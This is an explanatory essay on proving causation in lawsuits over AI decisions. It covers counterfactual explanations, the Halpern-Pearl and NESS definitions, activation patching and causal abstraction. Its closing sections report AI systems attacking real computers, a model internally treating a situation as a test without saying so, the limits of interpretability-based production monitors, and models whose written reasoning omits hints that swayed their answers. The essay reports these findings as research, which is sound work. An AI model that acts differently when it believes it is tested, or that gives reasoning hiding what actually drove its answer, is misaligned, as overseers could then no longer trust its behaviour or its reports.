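Changing one thing in the real world often changes others. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who moves to a better-paid job also starts again at zero for length of employment. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that grants a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of any extra salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance, which counts for $15,000 in the lender's formula.

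Karimi and colleagues therefore replace the nearest change with the least costly intervention, meaning one that sets a variable to a chosen value whatever would normally determine it. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. The calculation has three stages:

1. Infer the applicant's background circumstances from the actual facts.
2. Set the chosen variable to its new value.
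3. Recalculate everything that depends on it, and give the results to the lender's model.

They prove that, in general, acting only on the features changed in an ordinary counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work only if those features affect no others. Their own calculation requires a complete set of equations and no hidden common causes, conditions that are hard to meet when modelling the world outside the network.

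Courts must also consider what would have followed from a change. Teng (2026) argues in *Loss Counterfactuals* that private law, as a rule, measures loss against what would have happened without the wrong, with exceptions that need their own justification. In one of Teng's examples, A negligently destroys B's bicycle, but C would have innocently destroyed it later that day. If the comparison includes what C would have done, B has lost nothing.

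Which features should stay fixed therefore depends on the wrong. Suppose the lender in the example used a salary of $75,000 when the figure should have been $85,000. If the applicant's employer had wrongfully underpaid them by $10,000, then without the underpayment they would also have saved another $3,000 and the lender would have granted the loan, so the underpayment was a but-for cause of the refusal. Suppose instead that the applicant really earned $85,000 and a clerk mistyped the salary. The recorded bank balance would already be correct, and the same $10,000 correction to the salary would give a total of $210,000. The lender would still have refused the loan, so the clerk's error was not a but-for cause.

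Later research has mostly continued to aim at recourse, which means helping people get a better decision in future. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to uncertainty about the causal model. *RecourseBench* (2026) is a framework for evaluating recourse methods reproducibly, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) concerns tailoring them to individuals. Better causal models would also be useful in court, but tailoring would not, because what an applicant could most easily have changed is irrelevant to whether the defendant's wrong made a difference.

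### When the wrong is in the input

A counterfactual explanation fits the but-for test well in the case of the mistyped salary. The clerk's breach was entering a wrong value, so correcting the breach is the same as changing the input. The true salary determines the size of the change, so nobody needs a measure of distance to choose it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that counterfactual explanations can direct people to the data that mattered so that they can check it for mistakes, and they defend treating features as independent partly on this ground.

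Suppose a hospital receptionist puts someone else's blood test in a patient's file, and a program that assesses emergency patients then gives a low risk score. An expert can insert the right result, run the program again and see whether the score would have been high. The expert must also correct anything another system calculated from the wrong result, or some of the error will remain in the comparison.

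A breach can also affect a physical scene. If someone had a duty to maintain a street lamp near the van and carelessly let it fail, part of the darkness resulted from a breach. Under the formula for the braking case, a lamp that cut the darkness by half would have raised the score to 0.53, and the car would have braked. A lamp that cut it by 30% would have raised the score only to 0.49, and the car would not have braked. The expert would therefore need evidence of how bright the working lamp would have been, and could not use the daylight score of 0.64 instead. Showing that the lamp would have made the car brake would help a claim against whoever was responsible for maintaining it, but not a claim against the developer.

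Sometimes the original record is right and the error is in the software around the model. Judson and colleagues describe a hypothetical health program in which the model itself was correct, but the software used it wrongly and misclassified a patient's risk. Testing the model alone would miss the fault, so they analyse the whole program as it runs.

If a person acts on the output, the claimant also has to prove link 3, from output to action. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) finds that in some disputes over AI, the but-for question has become whether a human would have made the same decision without the system. That would be the wrong comparison for the misfiled blood test, because using the program was not the breach. Without the breach, the hospital would still have used the program, but with the right test result. The patient would need evidence that the doctor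 would have acted on the higher score.

### Explanations that the law already requires

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reviewed when American law requires people to explain their decisions. The circumstances varied greatly, but the content was fairly consistent. They concluded that an explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
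- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

Asking whether changing a factor would have changed the decision is close to the but-for test, because the person asking chooses the factor. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought AI systems could generally give such explanations, and recommended holding these systems to a similar standard as people for now.

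They also identified three conditions under which society expects an explanation: the decision affected someone else, knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and there is reason to suspect an error. A self-driving car suddenly veering off a clear road is enough reason to suspect one. Under strict liability, they note, the defendant's explanation for its decision is irrelevant to liability, although comparing the product with one that lacked the defect could still help the claimant prove causation.

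Some legally required explanations do not address the but-for question. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, usually no more than four. Barocas and colleagues report that the official guidance lets a lender choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. An applicant could receive a lawful notice without learning what would have changed the decision.

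The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to endorsing counterfactual explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this right. It added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

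This resembles what Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier, but the court was interpreting a right of access to information. It said the main purpose of this right is to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. The court also listed compensation among the rights that access to personal data can help people exercise, but it did not decide what proves causation in a claim for damages.

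CK also had reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet had told her. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, but according to the Austrian court, the actual assessment had treated her as uncreditworthy. The Court of Justice therefore required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". Even if that explanation had led CK to discover that a wrong address had lowered her score, in a claim for damages she would still have had to prove that the operator would have given her the contract if the address had been right.

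## Can formal definitions of causation handle the cases where the but-for test fails?

Suppose the car in the braking case ran on network B, the invented network that scores 0.42 in the accident scene, 0.48 without the van and 0.44 without the darkness. The car brakes at 0.50. Two firms supplied the network's training images. One carelessly included too few night scenes, which made the network weak in the dark. The other carelessly included too few pedestrians beside vehicles, which made it weak near vans. If only the first firm had taken care, the score would have been 0.44, and if only the second had, 0.48. Each firm can therefore truthfully say that its own care would not have prevented the accident. The car would have braked if both had taken care, but under the but-for test the claimant loses against both.

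Courts do not always accept that result, and computer scientists have written definitions of causation that avoid it. To apply these definitions, someone must first choose which variables to put in a model, and that choice can determine who counts as a cause.

### Two ways for the but-for test to fail

The two firms are an example of causes that are each sufficient alone. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the problem with a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes, and either is enough to burn the forest down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test.

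The test also fails when one cause pre-empts another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it plainly broke the bottle. Here Billy's throw did not contribute, because his rock never touched the bottle while it was whole.

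### How courts have responded

American courts faced the problem of two sufficient causes in fire cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a locomotive merged with other fires and burned the claimant's property. The Supreme Court of Minnesota held the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in causing the damage. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements, adopted this idea as the "substantial factor" test.

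The phrase gives little guidance on what to measure. In network B, darkness lowers the score by 0.42 in a clear scene but by only 0.02 if the van is already there, and experts could disagree about whether its effect is substantial. The Institute's third Restatement of Torts drops the phrase. It keeps the but-for test and adds that if several acts would each have been a but-for cause without the others, each counts as a factual cause. Under that rule, both firms in the example caused the collision.

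The claimant's case is weaker if the developer was careless only about the shortage of night images and nobody was at fault for the weakness near vans. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held a railway liable after its fire joined another of similar size, but accepted that a wrongdoer might escape liability if lightning had started the other fire. The third Restatement rejects that exception. If a developer's carelessness and an innocent cause were each enough to cause the harm, the developer might therefore be liable in one state and not in another.

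English law has the doctrine of material contribution. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from machines whose extraction system the employer had failed to maintain, but more came from a source that involved no breach. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from those machines had made a more than negligible contribution to the disease. The doctrine does not fit the two firms easily. Dust builds up in the lungs, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian does no more damage when the score is 0.42 than when it is 0.49.

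In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), the UK Supreme Court gave the example of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough, and thought it wrong to conclude that none of them caused its fall. But the case concerned insurance contracts, and English judges have had few occasions to apply the same reasoning to negligence.

*Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928) is an example of pre-emption with facts similar to the braking case. A rental company let out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian. If the driver never tried to brake, that inaction pre-empted the defect, and the Supreme Court of Alabama held that the company would not be liable.

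### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré into a single test intended to cover all these cases. Under his NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that actually occurred and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that event.

Darkness passes the test in network B. Darkness, the pedestrian's position, the network and the threshold were together enough to stop the car from braking. Without darkness, the remaining facts would give a score of 0.90. The van and each firm's carelessness pass in the same way. The arsonist and the lightning also both count as causes of the forest fire.

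Halpern objects that Wright's test never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Drinking poisoned tea looks sufficient for death, so Claire seems to have caused Pamela's death. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. But a person who drinks the tea dies whether or not that condition holds, so adding it does not make the set of conditions any more sufficient for death. One might also require that Pamela was not immune and received no antidote, and it is unclear where the list should stop.

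*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that equations can supply the missing precision, though Wright is sceptical of such formal accounts. Halpern had already written a definition of this kind in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). His definition agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

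### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. The definition starts from a structural causal model and the background circumstances of the event. A set of facts $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

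- AC1: the facts and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: changing $\vec{X}$ to some other values $\vec{x}'$, while holding some set of other variables $\vec{W}$ (possibly none) at their actual values $\vec{w}$, would have prevented the outcome.
- AC3: no smaller part of $\vec{X}$ also meets the first two conditions.

If $\vec{W}$ is empty and $\vec{X}$ is a single fact, AC2 is the but-for test. Every but-for cause is therefore an actual cause. In network A, removing either the darkness or the van makes the car brake, so each is an actual cause.

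For network B, the simplest model has three variables: darkness, the van, and the failure to brake, which occurs if either of the others is present. All three are present in the accident scene, so AC1 holds. Changing only darkness or only the van leaves the score below 0.50, even when the other variable is held at its actual value, so neither passes AC2 alone. Changing both raises the score to 0.90, so the pair passes AC2. It also meets AC3, because neither variable passes separately. Darkness and the van are therefore an actual cause only as a pair.

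Adding the two firms' carelessness to the model produces four such pairs. The car would have braked if both firms had taken care, if there had been neither darkness nor a van, or if one firm had taken care and the other firm's difficulty had been absent. Each firm's carelessness belongs to two of the pairs.

Read literally, this would mean that neither firm caused the collision, although the two did so together. Under both the third Restatement and the NESS test, each firm is a cause. Halpern calls the members of such a pair "parts of a cause" and notes that these are often what people ordinarily call causes. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, adopt the convention that part of a cause is a cause. A court would need the same convention to reach the Restatement's result.

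It would not be enough in every case. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50 kg, the companies are jointly a cause. If it takes 80 kg, only company A is a cause, and company B is not even part of one, because only A's discharge was enough by itself to kill the fish. Halpern thinks the law would typically count company B as a contributor too. The earlier versions of the definition do so if A could have dumped a smaller amount, such as 40 kg, because they allow the other variables to take values that never occurred.

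### The choice of variables

The definition distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's only if the model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hit the intact bottle. His rock did not hit it, and the calculation can hold that fact constant while removing Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause because removing it changes nothing. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle treats both children's throws alike.

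The same step reproduces the decision in *Saunders*. Here the extra variable records whether the driver pressed the brakes and they failed, which never happened. If we hold that variable constant and suppose the driver brakes, the car stops, so the driver's inaction is a cause and the bad brakes are not. Halpern compares such variables to evidence in a shooting trial about which side the bullet entered from.

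But the modeller can add similar variables to a case with two sufficient causes. Halpern does this with the forest fire, and the same method gives four different results for network B:

| Variables added to the model | Actual causes of the failure to brake |
|---|---|
| None | Darkness and the van jointly |
| Whether the van alone prevented braking | Darkness only |
| Whether darkness alone prevented braking | The van only |
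| Both of these, and whether the two together prevented braking | Darkness and the van separately |

In the second row, the van did not act alone, so the calculation holds that variable at "no". In that model, removing darkness then makes the car brake. All four models correctly predict what the car does in every combination of darkness and van, so further tests of the network's outputs could not show which model is right. A claimant suing over the shortage of night images would prefer the second row, and the developer would prefer the third.

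Halpern accepts that there may be no single right model and regards this as an advantage, because the dispute is then about which model better represents the world, a question lawyers already argue over. Wagner is more wary and warns that causal models are fallible human products, and that a deficient one gives wrong conclusions even from clean data.

A court could reasonably require that an added variable stand for something an expert can observe. The variable in *Saunders* can meet this requirement, because a driver presses the pedal before the brakes can fail. In network B, darkness and the van both lower a single score, and when both were present, nothing in the outputs corresponds to the van "alone" preventing braking. Without evidence of separate processes inside the network, the first row seems the most defensible.

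A modeller must also choose which alternatives are reasonable to consider. If a patient's assigned doctor forgets to treat him, the 99 other doctors in the hospital also failed to treat him, and each would be a cause in a model that included them all. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore rank situations by how normal they are and ignore alternatives less normal than what happened. Normally only the assigned doctor would treat the patient, so only that doctor is a cause. Halpern acknowledges that a modeller could use the ranking to defeat any claim of causation, but points out that the law sets some norms, such as a standard for the strength of seat belts. For the two firms, the relevant norm is reasonable care in choosing training images, which a court has to define before a modeller can use it.

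Researchers also disagree about the definition itself. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, refers to dozens of variations on Pearl's original proposal and argues that comparing their results on test cases cannot by itself produce a consensus. The paper then sets out twelve more definitions and recommends one.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility:

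$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election it is 1.

Darkness has a responsibility of 1 in network A but only 1/2 in network B, because there the van would have to be absent before the darkness mattered. The measure therefore distinguishes two networks with identical Shapley values. However, it does not provide shares of the damages, since darkness and the van each have a responsibility of 1 in network A, which adds up to 2. It is not a probability either, so a score of 1/2 cannot be compared with the balance of probabilities.

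The degree of blame averages responsibility over the situations that a person considered possible before acting. Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten is loaded, and nobody knows which. The person with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what a person should have known. Suppose a careful developer would have thought its network equally likely to resemble A or B. If the accident scene occurred, the developer's blame for the shortage of night images would be half of 1 plus half of 1/2, or 3/4.

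This somewhat resembles negligence, but the number does not show whether the developer acted unreasonably. The measures deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. A court deciding whether the developer took reasonable care would have to consider what else the developer could have done, such as collecting more night images, and what that would have cost.

### A program that finds every actual cause

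Checking three variables by hand is easy, but $n$ variables give up to $3^n$ combinations, because each variable can be part of the proposed cause, stay at its actual value, or respond to changes in the others. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, built a program that finds every minimal actual cause of a network's output. The program uses Boolean causal models, in which every variable is either true or false.

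Their main example is a bank's network that classifies loan applicants as high risk if it gives them a score of 0.50 or more. One applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure, and scores 0.66. The causal model states how these facts normally depend on one another, for example that negative cashflow without a guarantor tends to create unsecured exposure. The program finds two minimal causes:

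- High expenses. Changing them lowers the score to 0.41.
- Negative cashflow. Changing it takes the score below 0.50 only if unsecured exposure stays at its actual value.

The program uses a method called branch and bound to search sets of variables from smallest to largest, skipping any set that contains a cause it has already found. For each remaining set, it first leaves open which of the other variables stay fixed and which respond, and calculates a range that must contain every resulting score. If the whole range is at or above 0.50, no combination of fixed and responding variables can change the classification, so the program discards all the combinations at once. If the whole range is below 0.50, the set is a cause. Otherwise, the program picks one more variable and calculates two narrower ranges, one with that variable fixed and one with it responding.

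Strobel and colleagues tested it on randomly generated causal models and networks, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. It completed every run with up to 28 variables, taking a median of 34.5 seconds at that size. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables and all of them did at 34. Checking every combination directly worked only up to 20 variables. With ten variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 internal units had little effect on the running time.

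Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% returned more than one minimal cause, 13.0% returned exactly one and 18.3% returned none. An expert who reports a single cause may therefore omit others that are just as valid. This matters less in court than it does to an engineer looking for faults, because the claimant names the conduct and the expert can check whether it belongs to any of the causes.

The researchers also studied a network that selects households for review in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main food benefit in the United States. They wrote a causal model from the federal regulations, with ten basic facts about a household and ten more that follow from them. For instance, a household "has an elderly or disabled member" if it has an elderly member or a disabled one. The test households that the network flagged had only 11 distinct profiles, and the program analysed all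 of them.

The program found a median of 23 minimal causes per profile with the causal model and 50 when it treated the 20 facts as independent. Across all the profiles, the independent version found 1,118 causes, of which 167 (14.9%) were spurious because the proposed change no longer reversed the prediction once the program had updated the facts that depended on it. Strobel and colleagues caution that the figure is specific to this model and this network, which was right about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common answer.

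This case suits the method because the regulations state how the facts depend on one another, whereas no such text exists for a road at night. Strobel and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a correct causal model, but opposing experts are unlikely to agree on one.

### Networks that process images

A camera image has far more than 28 inputs. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, handle this with a very simple causal model. Each pixel is a variable that is either visible or masked, no pixel affects another, and the only outcome is whether the network still gives the image the same label. They argue that pixels can be treated as independent because covering part of a photograph does not alter the rest of it. Pixels in a photograph of a van are strongly correlated because of the van, not because they affect one another.

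Their tool, ReX, looks for a small set of pixels that is sufficient for the label when everything else is masked. It divides the image into four parts, tests which combinations preserve the label, divides the important parts further, and ranks the pixels by their degree of responsibility. It doesn't need access to the network's internals. Finding the smallest set is intractable, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes, so the results are approximate. The sets ReX finds average 3% to 5% of the image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the tool to medical images.

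A sufficient set does not answer the but-for question, so Kelly and Chockler also look for necessary sets, where masking the pixels changes the label. They can compute all their types of explanation in about six seconds per image on a standard network. In one photograph of a ladybug, a small sufficient set of pixels produced the label "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt. For a picture of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels preserved the label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.60 for the whole picture.

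The method has difficulty when the network has failed to detect something. In the braking case, the output to explain is "no pedestrian", and the network would presumably give a completely masked image the same label. Kelly and Chockler note that the sufficient explanation is then an empty set. Masking the van's pixels would also fail to reproduce the scene without the van, because it would put a blank patch beside the pedestrian instead of an empty road.

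An expert would do better to describe the scene with a few features that a court can understand, such as darkness, the van, rain and the pedestrian's clothing. Ten features, each present or absent, give 1,024 scenes. If the expert can produce a realistic image of each scene, the network can process them all, so no special search is needed. To include a firm's carelessness as a variable, the expert would also need to know how a network trained on better images would have scored those scenes.

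## Can experiments inside a network, or its own account, show why it gave an output?

In network B, darkness and the van were each enough to prevent the car from braking, and which of them counted as a cause depended on the causal model chosen. Tests of the network's outputs cannot settle that choice, but evidence of separate processes inside the network might. Suppose an expert found that darkness had erased the signal for a person's outline in an early layer, before the layers where a van interferes with it. The van would then resemble Billy's rock, which arrived after the bottle had shattered.

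Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network for evidence of why it gave an output. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the work as breaking a network into parts, finding what each part does, and putting the parts back together to explain the output. With a language model, an investigator can more easily read the explanation the model generates for its answer, but that explanation is itself an output and may not match the process that produced the answer.

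### Activation patching

A network processes its input in layers. Each unit in a layer produces a number, called an activation, which later layers use. Activation patching measures what an activation contributes by replacing it with its value from another run. With network A from the braking case, an expert could proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on the accident scene and record every activation. The score is 0.42.
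2. Do the same for a daylight version of the scene, with the van still there. The score is 0.64.
3. Choose a component, such as a group of units that responds to the outline of a person.
4. Run the accident scene again, but give that component its daylight activations and let the later layers calculate as usual.
5. Measure how far the score moves from 0.42 towards 0.64.

This tests whether restoring the component is sufficient to restore the output. To test whether the component is necessary, the expert does the reverse and copies its night activations into the daylight run. The results can differ sharply. Suppose the network relies on two components, one for outlines and one for colour contrast:

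| Outline activations from | Colour activations from | Score | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 0.64 | Yes |
| Night | Day | 0.59 | Yes |
| Day | Night | 0.57 | Yes |
| Night | Night | 0.42 | No |

Restoring the outline component in the accident scene raises the score from 0.42 to 0.57, which is 68% of the difference between night and day. Removing it from the daylight scene lowers the score from 0.64 to 0.59, or 23% of the difference, because the colour component is still working. One expert could truthfully tell a court that the outline component accounts for 68% of the effect, and another that it accounts for 23%. If braking had required both components, removing the outline component would have had a larger effect than restoring it.

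Real networks also have backups of this kind. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When they removed some of the components that supplied the name, others supplied it instead. An expert who tests only for necessity can therefore miss a component that helped produce the output.

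Patching resembles the but-for test because it changes one thing and lets the consequences follow. It also improves on attribution scores, because it measures the effect of a change the expert actually made. But it may create a combination of activations that never occurs in any real scene. The outline component could have its daylight values while everything around it has night values, and the later layers might respond in a way they never do on the road. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over this problem. Critics argued that some interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and control the output. That reply would satisfy an engineer who wants to fix the network, but a court wants to know what happened on the night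 of the accident, and a pathway that was dormant then played no part in it.

### Matching a simple model to a network

Patching one component at a time produces a list of effects, not yet an explanation a judge could follow. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter approach called causal abstraction. The researcher proposes a simple causal model, matches each of its variables to units in the network, and then intervenes on both the model and the network. The model counts as a description of the network if matching interventions have matching results.

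For network A, a simple model might state that the car fails to brake only if the scene is dark and there is a van. Suppose an expert claims that a certain group of units carries the variable "dark". To test this, the expert takes the accident scene as the base and a clear daytime scene as the source. In the simple model, changing "dark" to its value in the source makes the car brake. The expert then copies the group's activations from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network's score reaches 0.50. Repeating this for many pairs of scenes gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

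$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f_{b\leftarrow s}=A_{b\leftarrow s}\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $f_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the network's decision on base scene $b$ after the expert copies in activations from source scene $s$, and $A_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the simple model's decision after the matching change. The term $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two decisions agree and 0 when they differ. An accuracy of 1 means the decisions agree on all $N$ pairs.

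A lower accuracy can be misleading. The four scenes in the braking case make 16 pairs, counting each scene with itself. In 12 of them, the simple model's decision stays the same, either because the two scenes are equally dark or because the base scene has no van. A group of units with no effect on the output would therefore achieve an accuracy of 75%. An expert who reported that figure without explaining this would make worthless evidence seem strong.

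### Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfectly accurate explanation may not be the only one. Méloux and Portet's team trained very small networks so that they could list the possible explanations instead of sampling them. One network calculated XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for each of the two combinations that should give 1.

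The researchers tried the two main strategies in the field. In the first, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce the output by themselves, and then interpreted what each circuit's units do. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. In the second, they took two candidate algorithms and searched for units that matched each algorithm's variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The two strategies produced more than 45,000 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

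When each of the two hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These are toy networks, and nobody can list every explanation of a large one. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale should show why.

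Causal abstraction needs a map between the network's activations and the simple model's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that if this map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, they achieved 100% accuracy on the task with Mary and John using language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the map itself was supplying the answer. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, which are too simple to supply much of the answer, but this assumes that the network stores its information in a linear form.

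Networks with random weights are therefore a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper reports that attribution, circuit-finding and other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, and recommends testing every explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. A court could ask an expert to run the same analysis on a version of the car's network with random weights. If the explanation fits that version equally well, it is not evidence about the car.

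How much this matters in a lawsuit depends on what the explanations disagree about. Two experts might describe different circuits in network A but agree that the car would have braked in daylight. They would then give the same answer to the but-for question about darkness, and the court would not need to choose between the circuits. In network B, they might disagree about whether the darkness wiped out the outline signal before the van could interfere with it. The result under the Halpern-Pearl definition could depend on that. If both explanations passed every test equally well, the party with the burden of proof would lose on that point.

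Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that patching supports claims about the average effect of a change over the inputs tested, and that broader claims need further assumptions. A claimant often needs a narrower claim, about the one scene in dispute, where the effect may differ from the average. If the car recorded the camera image from that scene, the expert should run the experiment on it as well.

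### From complete explanations to partial ones

For several years, some researchers hoped to replace these piecemeal tests with a full account of how a network works. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, was a large step toward this. Anthropic's researchers trained a substitute for parts of a language model, built from units that are easier to interpret, and graphed how those units affected one another on a given prompt. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units for Texas and then units for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas units with ones for California, the answer became Sacramento. But they reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

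Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to seek a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms, but this proved difficult, and it now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar move at Google DeepMind a year earlier. One reason for Anthropic's change is especially relevant to lawyers. After several incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers, Lindsey sees a growing need to trace the root causes of particular events, including which facts in a model's surroundings drove its decisions.

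One promising tool translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. They scored the pair on how closely the reconstruction matched the original. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model was representing the situation as a test, although its written output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so such findings need independent checks, which the researchers carried out.

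Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools are also changing quickly. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* a new version of another tool for reading out the concepts a model represents, after finding that noisy data had corrupted the averages in the old one. An expert who used the old version in a lawsuit might have to explain why the new one gives a different reading.

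Some researchers have not lowered their ambitions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers wrongly concluded from early examples that single units mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the units in the last layer of a well-known early image network were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis, but the result is encouraging for the braking case, which also concerns images. An expert who knew that a unit responds to human outlines would know where to experiment, but would still have to show what the unit contributed to the score of 0.42.

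### The reasons that a language model gives

The network in the braking case produces only a score, but many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) place the study of this text outside mechanistic interpretability because this work does not examine the network itself, though they think it may well be useful. The model processes the text before answering, so the text can affect the answer, but it can also omit factors that mattered.

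In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint, such as a remark that a professor had chosen a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so greater detail did not indicate a more complete explanation.

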